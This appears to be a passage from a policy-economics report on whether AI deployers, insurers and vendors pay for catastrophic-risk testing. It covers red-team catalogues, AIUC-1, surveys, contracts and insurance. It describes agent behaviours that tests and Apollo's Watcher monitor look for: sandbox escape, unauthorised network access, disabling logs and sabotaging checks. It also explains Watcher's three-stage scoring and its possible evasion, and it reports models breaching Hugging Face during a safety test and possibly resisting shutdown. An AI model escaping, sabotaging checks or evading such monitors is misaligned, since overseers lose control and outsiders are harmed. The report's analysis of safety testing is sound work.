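Neither result measures uplift, so neither alone is a good measure of real danger. A content test is more useful when the bank also knows what the model can do. Suppose the developer's evaluation found that the model gives novices substantial help with a dangerous task, so the developer trained it to refuse. The bank then retrains the model on its own documents, and the share of weapons requests it refuses falls from 99 per cent to 80 per cent. The developer's tests of the original model would not reveal this drop, but a cheap content test would. With both results, the bank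 would know that it had weakened an important safeguard.

It is reasonable for the developer to measure what the model can do and for the deployer to check that its own changes haven't removed the model's protections. This requires the deployer to see the developer's results, and to run the content test on the modified model to check those protections rather than to avoid embarrassing publicity.

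### A second catalogue and the OWASP list

Enkrypt AI's *Risk Category Catalog* lists 35 types of test in eight categories. One of the 35 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Nine cover privacy or security, four cover legal liability and four cover brand. The brand category includes content that the customer "would never endorse if it leaked".

Mass-casualty weapons are the subject of one of Enkrypt AI's 35 entries, or nearly 3 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent of Promptfoo's. The difference means little because the two catalogues group tests differently. Enkrypt AI has a single entry for prompt injection, including the indirect kind, where Promptfoo has several, and it lists tests for AI agents in a separate guide. Mass-casualty weapons are one subject among many in both catalogues, and the tests in both check whether the product will produce forbidden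 content.

Enkrypt AI uses the language of catastrophic-risk testing in places. Its security and fraud category covers risks where a model "could materially uplift" fraud, identity theft or malware development. But Enkrypt AI reports its results as attack success rates. These have no comparison group, so they cannot show uplift, though a buyer could easily think they do.

The weapons test also comes as part of a package. A customer who selects Enkrypt AI's "safety and harm" category gets all seven of its test types, including CBRN, unless they narrow the selection. Promptfoo's harmful-content collection works in much the same way. A bank could therefore test its chatbot for weapons content without anyone there deciding that it was worth testing for. This fits the prediction that deployers might buy such a test if it were cheap enough. It also means that a record of the purchase would be weak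 evidence that the bank was concerned about catastrophe.

Customers can order by standard instead of by subject. Enkrypt AI offers six frameworks for this purpose, and a customer who names one gets the tests that correspond to it. One of them is the Top 10 for LLM applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software flaws. Promptfoo maps its security tests to the same list. The ten entries in the 2025 edition are:

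- prompt injection
- disclosure of sensitive information
- weaknesses in the supply chain
- poisoned data or models
- careless handling of a model's output
- excessive agency, meaning an AI system with more power to act than it needs
- leaks of the system prompt (the standing instructions)
- weaknesses in the databases that a model searches
- misinformation
- unlimited consumption of computing power

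The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is written for developers, so it understandably has no entry about weapons. A bank that tests its chatbot against the list does something useful, but the results show almost nothing about whether the model could help make a pathogen. Excessive agency is the entry closest to catastrophic risk, because an agent with fewer powers can do less damage if it acts against its operator's wishes.

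### A certificate that mentions catastrophe

AIUC-1, another of Enkrypt AI's six frameworks, is a better candidate for a counterexample. It is a standard for AI agents, which not only produce text but also take actions such as calling software tools or moving money. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. A company that passes an audit receives a twelve-month certificate.

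The January 2026 version of AIUC-1 has 49 requirements in six domains, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. The two requirements in the Society domain are to prevent the use of the AI system for cyberattacks and to prevent catastrophic misuse, including misuse related to CBRN weapons. Aguardic, a compliance vendor, describes both as mandatory. The standard is aimed at deployers and requires them to address mass-casualty weapons, which the simplest form of the theory would not predict.

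How much the standard requires is less clear. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the Safety and Society domains, because documentation alone can satisfy the requirements there (Zeltser, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*). Other second-hand accounts of the standard conflict. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* gives the wording of both Society requirements as "Implement or document guardrails", which would allow a company to pass on paperwork. LatticeFlow AI's paraphrase says companies must have "implemented and documented" the guardrails, so paperwork alone would not be enough.

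Zeltser's claim looks too broad for the Safety domain. CompliancePoint and LatticeFlow AI both list requirements in that domain for outside testers to examine the agent at least every three months. Mindgard, which sells such testing, also says in *AIUC-1 Explained* that documents are not enough for Safety, Security and Reliability. Mindgard's list leaves out Society, which gives Zeltser's claim some support in the domain most relevant to this report.

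The Society requirements may involve more evidence than their one-sentence summaries suggest, because AIUC-1 can list several kinds of evidence under a single requirement. For example, myctrl.tools' *Establish AI acceptable use policy* shows a policy document and a technical setting that detects violations as separate items under the requirement to have an acceptable-use policy.

Neither the "or" version nor the "and" version requires a test, so the choice between them matters less than it first appears. In LatticeFlow AI's list, six of the 49 requirements have third-party testing in their titles. They cover attacks on the system, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, risks that the customer defines, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the use of software tools. None of the six is in the Society domain. A certified company must have outsiders check every three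 months whether its agent gives angry responses, but it does not have to have them test for catastrophic misuse.

The testing could still cover weapons in other ways. A company could name them as one of its own high-risk categories, and the quarterly testing would then apply. AIUC also runs its own technical tests before the audit. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) lists their subjects as "including but not limited to" hallucinations, prompt injection, data leakage, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs, so weapons could be included. (Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited to audit against the standard.) But both kinds of test would assess the agent's guardrails, not the underlying model's uplift.

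The standard only partly directs companies to the developer for the missing information, which weakens the case for leaving it out. CompliancePoint summarises one requirement as checking the suppliers of foundation models for "data handling, PII [personally identifiable information] controls, security, and compliance". Another is to keep a collection of model cards, which are developers' published descriptions of their models and often include some safety results. A bank could meet that requirement by filing the model card without asking whether the developer had tested for weapons uplift, or how well. Requiring companies to read the results and respond to them would cost very little more.

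The certificate also applies to an agent the company chooses, rather than to a model. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so companies have some freedom to decide what the audit covers. A bank buying a certified product would need to check that it was getting the same agent as the one audited, with the same tools and model version.

### Coding agents and loss of control

The catalogues come much closer to catastrophic-risk testing in the case of coding agents. Promptfoo's June list has fifteen tests for them, two of which are bundles of the others. Their purposes include finding out whether an agent:

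- reads or changes files outside the workspace that its operator assigned
- makes network connections without authorisation
- hides sensitive data in its output
- leaves behind changes that leak data after the task has ended
- weakens the checks on its work instead of fixing the code

Most people would call these loss-of-control tests if a developer ran them on an unreleased model. People who worry about loss of control fear a large-scale version of what an agent does when it escapes its sandbox (the closed environment in which it is supposed to work), reaches the internet without permission and sabotages the checks on its own behaviour. Porcaro described breaches of outside services during OpenAI's testing, so such behaviour isn't hypothetical.

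This is evidence against the strong claim that product testing has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but not against the economic theory. A company is directly harmed when its coding agent leaks passwords or disables its own checks, so it has a reason to pay for tests of this behavior even if it doesn't care about wider dangers.

The overlap is limited, partly because several of the tests involve an attacker who hides instructions in material that the agent reads. These tests measure resistance to manipulation more than what the agent would do on its own. The test for sabotaged checks is closer to the central worry, since an agent may cheat simply because cheating is easier than doing the task. Even there, passing shows only that the agent behaved acceptably in the situations that the testers set up. It doesn't show whether the agent *could* defeat stronger controls, which would take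 a capability evaluation, or whether it behaved well because it recognised a test.

A test's name doesn't reliably show whether it overlaps with tests for catastrophic risks. Promptfoo has a test called "goal misalignment", a term that AI safety researchers use for systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend. The test, one of Promptfoo's brand tests, checks whether a product recognises that a measurable target may differ from the real objective. A customer-service chatbot, for example, might need to recognise that shorter calls don't necessarily make customers happier. This is useful to know, but an AI system could explain the difference very well and still pursue the wrong goal.

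Under Calabresi's principle, the bank bears some responsibility for loss of control because it decides which files, passwords and payment systems its agent can reach. Suppliers already sell deployers something close to the right kind of test for this part of catastrophic risk.

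## What buyers say, and what they bought after the incidents of 2026

Every year, consultants ask companies like the bank what worries them about AI. Most of the answers concern systems that make mistakes, leak data or let hackers in, much as the theory predicts. But respondents choose from a list that somebody else wrote, and it may leave out what they fear most.

### The answers on offer

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report on 1,719 people, at all levels of their organisations, whom the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed between 4 May and 8 June. One question was which AI risks their organisations were working to mitigate. There were fifteen to choose from:

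- inaccuracy, explainability, and equity and fairness
- privacy, copyright and other intellectual property, and regulatory compliance
- two kinds of AI-driven cyberattack (exploiting technical flaws and deceiving people)
- reputation, job losses and environmental impact
- unauthorised or unintended action, physical safety, national security and political stability

The survey didn't list weapons, mass casualties or loss of control as options. The four risks in the last line come closest, but all of them are ambiguous. A bank might tick "national security" because it avoids Chinese models, and a warehouse operator might tick "physical safety" because of its robots. "Unauthorised or unintended action" covers an agent that deletes the wrong file as well as one that breaks into another company. So the survey can't show that buyers are indifferent to catastrophe.

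A company can also mitigate a risk without paying anyone to test for it. The bank, for example, can reduce unauthorised actions by requiring an employee to approve every payment.

About 6 per cent of the survey's respondents credit AI with at least 5 per cent of their organisation's operating profit and call its effect significant. Their organisations are much more likely than others to be addressing unauthorised actions and AI-driven exploitation of technical flaws. These organisations also use far more AI agents, so they have more to lose when an agent misbehaves. However, the group has only 92 members, and their companies may simply be better run.

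The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) has figures that can be compared with the previous year's. According to the news site CoinGeek, the sample was 804 leaders in 92 countries, including 105 chief executives and 316 heads of information security.

| Answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry about generative AI is data leaks | 22% | 34% |
| Main worry about generative AI is attackers' growing abilities | 47% | 29% |
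| Organisation has a process for assessing the security of its AI tools | 37% | 64% |
| Not confident that their country could respond well to a major cyber incident | 26% | 31% |

The third row comes closest to measuring testing, and its figure rose steeply. It combines the 40 per cent of organisations that review their AI tools periodically with the 24 per cent that do so once. These reviews are security assessments, not tests for catastrophic risk. The last row suggests that people think about national-scale damage when asked, but it doesn't show whether they would pay to reduce it.

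Chief executives worry most about fraud and second most about weaknesses in AI systems, while security chiefs worry most about ransomware, according to the World Economic Forum. Both groups fear for their own companies.

Other surveys give similar results. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026*, 74 per cent of respondents name inaccuracy as a risk and 72 per cent name cybersecurity. Nearly two-thirds say security and risk concerns are the main obstacle to using AI agents fully. In a KPMG survey reported by the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, 44 per cent called cybersecurity and misuse by employees their most serious problems.

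Companies seem able to worry about losses that most of them haven't had. In an earlier McKinsey survey, which IDM's *McKinsey* summarises, 30 per cent of respondents had suffered from inaccurate AI output but only 10 per cent had experienced cybersecurity problems. Yet about equal numbers now call each a risk. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different questions. Still, the novelty of AI catastrophes probably isn't the whole reason that companies don't pay to prevent them.

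### What companies tell investors

Companies can describe risks to investors in their own words. Their lawyers also want every conceivable danger on record in case shareholders sue, so a long list of risks doesn't prove deep concern.

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the document that a company must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, a rival in AI, listed its own risks in 38 pages out of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

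Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that criminals could use its models to develop weapons, and that a model might resist shutdown. It also says that a serious incident at *any* leading developer could expose the whole industry to public anger and sweeping regulation. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to want its competitors to test well, which the earlier calculation for a single developer did not include.

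The blogger thezvi thinks the filing still plays down the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats controlling AI as an ordinary engineering problem. Both descriptions can be accurate, since many of the 93 pages cover routine matters such as keeping staff and obtaining chips.

The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic as saying that new abilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". This may be the most important admission for a bank that relies on the developer's tests, because it weakens the argument that deployers can leave everything to the developer. But it is a poor reason to make every bank repeat those tests, which would probably miss the same abilities again. A bank could do more good by reporting surprising behaviour it sees in daily use.

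Deployers seem to plan for a narrower set of risks. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, an article from the law firm Hunton, reports that corporate AI risk assessments usually cover exaggerated claims about the company's AI, biased hiring tools, output that infringes copyright, and hallucinations. Fewer assessments cover AI systems that act on their own, and the article urges companies to prepare for "the rogue agent" too. It gives no figures, and Hunton sells advice on these risks, but its account agrees with the surveys.

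Even they set the largest disasters aside in one sentence, because insurance would hardly matter if AI did harm on the scale of a civilisation. That is reasonable advice for a policyholder. It also means that a company can leave catastrophe out of its planning before anyone asks what a test would cost.

### April and July

Two events in 2026 gave deployers new reasons to consider catastrophic risks. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable at hacking that Anthropic initially offered it only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that the models did this on their own during a safety test. California has since sued OpenAI and called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control",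 according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Both events threatened companies directly, so the theory predicts that deployers would respond by protecting themselves, but not that they would start commissioning uplift studies.

The July breach also showed a limit to what any customer's testing could do. Being a careful buyer would not have helped Hugging Face, because the models that breached it were still inside OpenAI's testing process, and only OpenAI could have tested them or contained them properly.

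### What deployers did next

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives the most direct account of companies changing their behaviour. In a reply to a critic, which thezvi reprints in full, he says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but held back general release until June. He says that because of the delay, many companies secured their systems before such models became widely available.

Amodei was defending an expensive decision, and he doesn't say how many companies he means. If he is right, the companies repaired their own software, as self-interest would suggest. Nothing in his account implies that they tested Mythos, and they had little need to, because its developer had already restricted it as dangerous.

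Buyers don't appear to have punished OpenAI much for what happened in July. Thezvi puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months, but thinks Anthropic still struggled relative to OpenAI. His explanations include OpenAI's impressive new model, customers' dislike of several of Anthropic's models, and problems with how long the service for one Anthropic model keeps data. He doesn't list safety incidents. This is one observer's reading of one quarter, and large contracts take longer than that to end. Anthropic had hacking incidents too, so switching to it wouldn't have given customers a supplier with a clean record.

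Governments may be an exception among deployers. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports a significant increase in interest from the US government and plans for a Washington office that will cover, among other subjects, the implications of loss of control for government procurement. A government that buys AI would bear much more of the harm from a national disaster than a bank would, so it has more reason to ask about the risk of one. However, interest doesn't show that the government has bought any testing, and this account comes from an organisation that hopes for more interest.

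The earliest sign of a change among banks would probably be a bank asking every AI supplier for its biological test results, or a banking supervisor asking how quickly a bank can shut down its agents. The surveys above don't cover tenders or supervisors' letters, so such a change could have happened without appearing in them.

The available evidence does not show that deployers have moved towards testing for catastrophic risks. The best-documented change is a growing interest in security and in monitoring AI agents.

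### A monitor for sale

Apollo Research became known for testing whether advanced models deceive the people who run them. It now also sells Watcher, which monitors the coding agents that companies use. Apollo's *Announcing Watcher Live* begins its sales pitch with recent cases of agents that escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

Watcher Live checks an agent's actions in three stages:

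1. Fixed rules approve or deny the obvious cases, such as reading an ordinary file. In Apollo's own traffic, this settles 55 per cent of actions.
2. A cheap AI model looks at the rest and passes on the suspicious ones, about 6 per cent of all actions.
3. A stronger model gives each of these a severity score from 1 to 10, and Watcher blocks the action if the score reaches the customer's threshold.

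Apollo defines severity as the loss of control that an action causes or reveals. An agent that installs an unapproved package might score 4, and one that sends money without permission would score 9. Watcher looks for actions such as deleting data, disabling logs and starting an unsupervised second agent. Like the coding-agent tests, it deals with loss of control on a small scale.

A score of 10, though, means an event that could be catastrophic for the *organisation*, such as the theft of its private code. An action that ruined the bank and one that killed a million people would both score 10. Watcher always blocks actions that score 9 or 10, but below that each customer chooses how strict to be according to its tolerance for risk.

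Apollo says that the standard version catches 93 per cent of high-severity failures and all of those scored 9 or 10. Most of the severity labels came from AI models that Apollo had checked against about a hundred human judgements. Apollo tested the monitor by inserting failures into records of real coding sessions, so the result covers failures that it thought of in advance. A capable agent trying to avoid the monitor might escape detection more often. A monitor is also not a capability evaluation, because it covers only what an agent attempts.

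Watcher, Apollo's product for monitoring coding agents, predates both incidents. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s product vision* (2026) described the plans for it on 20 January, and Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) announced its launch on 17 February. Apollo says many organisations now use Watcher and more are inquiring, which sounds plausible after the incidents, though Apollo has an obvious interest in saying so.

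The product's existence is also weaker evidence of demand than an ordinary security product's would be. When Apollo became a company, it sought investors who shared its aim of reducing extreme risks (Apollo Research, 2026), and such investors might fund a product before customers wanted it.

Apollo acknowledges that customers find the benefits hard to value because nobody can easily estimate what a given bad action would have cost. It is working on better estimates. A security chief who can't put a price on a deleted database has far less chance of pricing an avoided catastrophe.

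Many deployers may never buy a separate monitor, because AI developers now supply one themselves. Anthropic's "auto mode" decides whether a Claude coding agent may take its next action, and OpenAI has a similar system. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* lists 2026 pilot projects with both developers, in which Apollo attacked these monitors to look for weaknesses. OpenAI is working with Apollo to fix the ones Apollo found. Thousands of companies share these monitors, so having developers supply them and work with Apollo to test them is roughly the division of labour Calabresi would have wanted.

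### Where the buyer's losses overlap with everyone else's

The rule for buying a test applies to a monitor too: the deployer's own savings have to exceed the price.

Suppose the bank spends $2 million a year on coding agents. Apollo estimates that Watcher adds 3 to 5 per cent to the cost of running an agent, or $60,000 to $100,000 a year for the bank, plus whatever Apollo charges for a licence. The bank thinks it has a 3 per cent chance each year that an agent will destroy or leak data at a cost of $10 million, and that monitoring would cut this to 1 per cent. The expected saving is 0.02 × $10 million = $200,000 a year. The bank buys the monitor to protect itself, and the public benefits from any reduction in wider danger without paying for it.

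The externality returns when the bank chooses its settings. Say a stricter threshold would interrupt the engineers often enough to cost $50,000 a year. It would prevent no more ordinary accidents, but would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in ten million. That is worth $100,000 to society and at most $2,000 to a bank with $20 billion to lose. The bank leaves the threshold where it is. (Costs matter to these buyers: in the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, one in five respondents said that operating costs already limited their use of AI.)

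How far private and public losses overlap depends on the type of harm.

**Cyberattacks on the deployer.** A company's interest in preventing cyberattacks on itself overlaps heavily with the public's interest in preventing a catastrophe. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes Anthropic's filing, which says a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated its coding tool in 2025 to attack about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. Each target had a strong reason to defend itself. A national-scale cyberattack would consist largely of many such break-ins, so each company that repairs its systems makes the larger disaster a little harder to cause. The overlap isn't complete, though. The World Economic Forum mentions a hacker who opened a floodgate at a Norwegian hydropower dam in 2025 and released 500 litres of water a second for four hours. In such a case, the dam's owner loses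 some water and reputation, but people downstream could lose much more.

Even so, a company in this position buys better defences, because it doesn't need to know exactly how well a particular model can hack and can get a rough idea from the developer's results. A shared loss therefore doesn't necessarily lead companies to pay for testing.

The overlap is also large for **agents that the deployer runs**, which is why suppliers can sell monitors as well as the coding-agent tests in Promptfoo's catalogue. It shrinks if the agent harms outsiders. If the Hugging Face attack had come from a customer's agent, Hugging Face would have suffered first, and the customer might have paid later if a court ordered it to.

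**Models that the deployer retrains.** Some companies download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and train it further on their own data. The original developer never sees the result. A drug company that trains a model on years of unpublished virus research might give it a dangerous ability that no existing test has measured. The company has a reason to secure the model, which contains its trade secrets, but the victims of any misuse would still be people outside the company. The problem is much smaller for a bank that trains a model on card disputes. The training might weaken the model's refusals, but an attacker can already download the original model and remove them.

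**Biological weapons.** There is almost no overlap here. A pandemic would hurt the bank along with everybody else, but no test the bank could buy would noticeably change the odds of one. The danger is real. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that unnamed people had tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press story that WDBO carried. Anthropic could see those attempts, and the bank could not have, because they came through Anthropic's own service.

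Some customers may even have a reason to want less protection. Amodei says that Anthropic's biological filters are strict enough to block many legitimate requests, that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. This is again Anthropic's favorable account of itself, but the incentive he describes makes sense. A biologist whose question is wrongly blocked suffers all of the inconvenience and gets almost none of the benefit when the filter stops a terrorist. If he is right, buyers not only decline to pay for safety in biology but also make it expensive for developers to provide.

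### Why 2026 can't settle the cause

It is hard to judge the incidents' effect by comparing deployers' behaviour before and after them, first because that behaviour was already changing. The share of organisations that assess the security of their AI tools rose by 27 percentage points, to 64 per cent, in the World Economic Forum's survey, which appeared in January, three months before Mythos. If next year's figure is 80 per cent, the 16-point rise would not show that the incidents made companies more careful, and the slowdown from the previous rise would not show that they made companies less careful.

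Deployers also had more to protect by the end of the year. Among organisations with revenue above $1 billion, the share using AI agents on a large scale rose from 27 to 40 per cent between McKinsey's last two surveys. A company with twice as many agents would probably spend more on monitoring them even without the attack on Hugging Face. Respondents to the latest survey answered after the news about Mythos but before the July breach, so the survey doesn't cleanly measure conditions either before or after the year's incidents.

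A comparison group would help. Researchers could look at companies that run agents and companies that don't, and calculate

(estimated effect) = (change in spending among companies with agents) − (change among companies without)

If spending on AI testing rose by 30 per cent in the first group and 20 per cent in the second, the estimate would be 10 percentage points. But both groups read the same news, which would make the estimate too low, and companies with agents were adding more during the same months, which would make it too high.

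Comparing orders after two kinds of news would better answer this report's question. Mythos and the July breach were about hacking, which threatens companies directly. Anthropic's September report included attempted misuse for biological weapons, which mostly threatens people outside those companies. If deployers buy to limit their own losses, orders for security products should have risen after the hacking news and barely changed after the biological weapons news. Vendors such as Promptfoo and Enkrypt AI sell tests for both risks, so they could check this in their records.

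## What losses, contracts and insurance policies show

Vendors keep their order books private, but court rulings, contracts and insurance filings are often public. People also word these documents more carefully than survey answers, because the wording determines who pays.

### What AI has cost companies so far

The best-known ruling against a deployer involved very little money. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, rejecting its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost to the airline at CAD 812 and lists it alongside three far larger sums.

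| Case | Sum | Do enterprise tests look for this fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot misstated the refund rules | CAD 812, awarded | Yes, as a hallucination or an unauthorised promise |
| Fraudsters impersonated executives of Arup, an engineering firm, with a deepfake | $25 million, lost | No, because the attackers supplied the AI |
| Google's AI Overviews allegedly defamed someone | $110 million, claimed | Yes, as a false statement |
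| Anthropic settled a copyright case | $1.5 billion, agreed | Barely, because the dispute was over books it had copied |

CSIS treats all four cases as the same failure, in which a system confidently produces false content. That description fits Air Canada and perhaps Google, but Arup was the victim of a human fraud, and Anthropic's trouble came from how it obtained its data. Of the four, only Air Canada paid, as a deployer, for its own product's mistake.

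Deployers face larger claims that courts have yet to settle. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action, the plaintiffs accuse Workday, which supplies hiring software, of discrimination. They do not accuse the developer of any model behind the software. Data leaks are harder to price. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers use hidden instructions against a user who had not clicked on anything. The paper does not put a sum on it.

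The wider record of AI incidents and lawsuits involves much the same risks as the test catalogues. According to RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), misinformation dominates the recorded incidents, and intellectual property dominates the lawsuits. CSIS cites an estimate of about 800 consumer cases over AI against US businesses in 2025, up 140 per cent in a year. A bank's lawyers can therefore cite a real case to support almost every enterprise test they ask for, but they have no such case to support an uplift study.

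That absence is weak evidence that the danger is small. If AI had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be a 96 per cent chance of seeing none in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. A company or insurer that budgets from past losses will spend nothing on such a risk until it is too late.

### What the contracts pass on

OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the amount that customer paid in the previous twelve months. Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms, according to CSIS. The main exception is intellectual property, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google protect customers against other people's claims. They don't extend that protection to deaths, injuries, AI-driven cyberattacks or harm done by agents acting on their own.

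Suppose the bank from the earlier examples pays its developer $2 million a year. If the chatbot causes a $10 million loss, the bank can recover at most $2 million and bears the other $8 million. The cap gives the bank a good reason to test the chatbot for ordinary faults.

The cap hardly affects the weapons test, which was worth $200 to the bank at a 1 per cent chance of liability. The prospect of recovering $2 million from the developer lowers that value by

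0.000001 × 0.01 × $2 million = $0.02

Without a cap on liability, the bank could try to recover its whole loss from the developer, and the test might be worth nothing to the bank. The contract therefore preserves the bank's incentive to test the model, but that incentive was already about $499,800 too small.

Because the cap limits what customers can recover under their contracts, their claims give the developer little reason to test for disasters. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, so strangers injured in a catastrophe could still sue the developer for everything it has.

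OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid customers to develop weapons with their models. This protects the developer if a customer does so, but it doesn't oblige a customer such as a bank to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon. It may also discourage the bank from testing for this, since a serious attempt to extract weapons instructions looks like the forbidden use. To run such a test, the bank would need the developer's permission and probably its help.

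The bank is unlikely to get a contractual promise that the developer has tested the model properly. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker that CSIS quotes, says AI contracts typically contain no performance warranties. Large deployers mostly accept non-negotiable terms because only a handful of companies sell frontier models.

### Insurers step back

Most insurance policies that might pay for AI losses don't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and the broker Aon puts more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk in that category, according to a Wall Street Journal article that ran in Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

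Insurers have begun to end the silence. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of Verisk, writes standard wording that American insurers can adopt. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for commercial general liability policies, which cover harm that a business does to outsiders. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, describes what each one removes:

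- CG 40 47: bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI
- CG 40 48: personal and advertising injury only
- CG 35 08: harm from the company's products and completed work

By April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed to use these forms or their own equivalents. Rosanes also reports 2,369 exclusion records across 49 states by the middle of the year. He describes them as "already in force", which is probably too strong, because Bloomberg Law describes the same records as filings, and a filing only gives an insurer the option of excluding AI. AIG, for example, adopts ISO's forms automatically and has said it has no current plans to use this one.

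Berkley has gone furthest. Its "absolute" exclusion, quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anybody. Read literally, it would exclude losses from a terrorist's use of AI as well as the policyholder's. Insurance brokers dislike the trend, and Marsh, the largest, has told insurers that it will advise clients to avoid those that impose AI exclusions.

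It might seem that companies would take less care of a risk once insurers refuse to discuss it, but for ordinary faults the effect should be the opposite. The bank's $50,000 injection test was worth $300,000 when the bank bore the whole $10 million cost of a breach. If an insurer would pay all but the first $1 million, the test is worth only a tenth as much, $30,000, which is less than its price. An exclusion puts the full loss back on the bank and makes the test worth buying again. (Cyber policies cover most data breaches, so the new general liability exclusions wouldn't have this effect on a breach. They could have it on a chatbot that defames somebody.)

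The weapons test gains almost nothing from an exclusion, because insurance never covered more than a sliver of a trillion-dollar loss.

### Policies written for AI

Some insurers instead sell cover specifically for AI. Leung and colleagues used public materials to code how 26 insurance products and exclusions treat 55 AI threats. Four of the specialists they describe are start-ups that arrange cover backed by larger insurers.

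| Specialist | Start | What is public about the cover | Threats covered, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | July 2025 | Up to $50 million, tied to the AIUC-1 audit | 44 |
| Armilla | April 2025 | Up to $25 million since January 2026 | 30 |
| Testudo | January 2026 | For mid-sized companies, with backing from Lloyd's | 22 |
| Vouch | 2024 | For technology start-ups, with Hiscox | — |

The last column shows what the companies advertise. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if a product page named it or used wording broad enough to include it, and they call the result an upper bound. The policies can be much narrower. Bloomberg Law warns that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its stated purpose, while others exclude any system the customer can't explain, which could rule out every large language model.

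The list of threats draws mainly on security catalogues such as OWASP's and includes hallucination, data poisoning, rogue agents and deepfake fraud. None of its eight groups is about weapons or mass casualties.

According to Hindustan Times, policies for AI risks often depend on simulations of how likely the system is to make errors, which amount to a de facto audit. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. AIUC comes closest to addressing weapons, but its AIUC-1 standard requires only guardrails against catastrophic misuse, not outside tests.

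No insurer appears to require an uplift study or a capability evaluation as a condition of cover, or to quote a price for catastrophic AI risk. Underwriters' questions are mostly private, so an exception could exist. But Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that insurers have no appetite for covering AI catastrophes. He is a research fellow at AIUC (the research predates his job there), so he has good reason to notice if a competitor offered such cover.

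The largest developers face the same shortage of insurance. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, enough to pay for 0.03 per cent of the losses from a $1 trillion disaster. Testudo's chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. EconoFact reports that some have considered setting investors' money aside instead.

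This partly contradicts the earlier prediction that companies would use contracts and insurance to limit their exposure to catastrophic losses. Contracts do limit that exposure, but insurance mostly can't, even for a company willing to pay for it.

### Why an insurer might buy the test, and why it doesn't

In principle, an insurer has more reason than any bank to buy a catastrophic-risk test. Trout gives the example of a fireproof house, which also protects its neighbours. The owner has little reason to pay for that protection, but an insurer that covers the whole street gains from every house the fire doesn't reach. Similarly, an insurer of a hundred banks could pay for one test of the model they all rent and end the free riding.

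The trouble is the limit on each policy. Suppose the hundred banks each have a one-in-a-million risk that the test would remove, courts would certainly hold them liable, and each has a policy that pays up to $50 million. The test is then worth

100 × 0.000001 × $50 million = $5,000

to the insurer. The banks together valued it at $2 million under the same assumption, because each had $20 billion to lose. By capping its payments, the insurer has also capped its interest in the outcome.

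Insurers have a strong reason to worry about smaller failures of a shared model. Suppose 1,000 policyholders each have a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will almost never face more than 20 of them in a year. But if they all depend on one flaw in one model, nobody claims in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year the insurer owes $1 billion. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses accumulating across policyholders in this way.

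A $500,000 test that cut the chance of such a flaw from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would save this insurer $1 million on average. So insurers might come to pay for serious tests of popular models, but they would be looking for errors that produce a thousand ordinary claims. A test for those errors wouldn't necessarily reveal anything about pathogens.

### Punitive damages for warning signs

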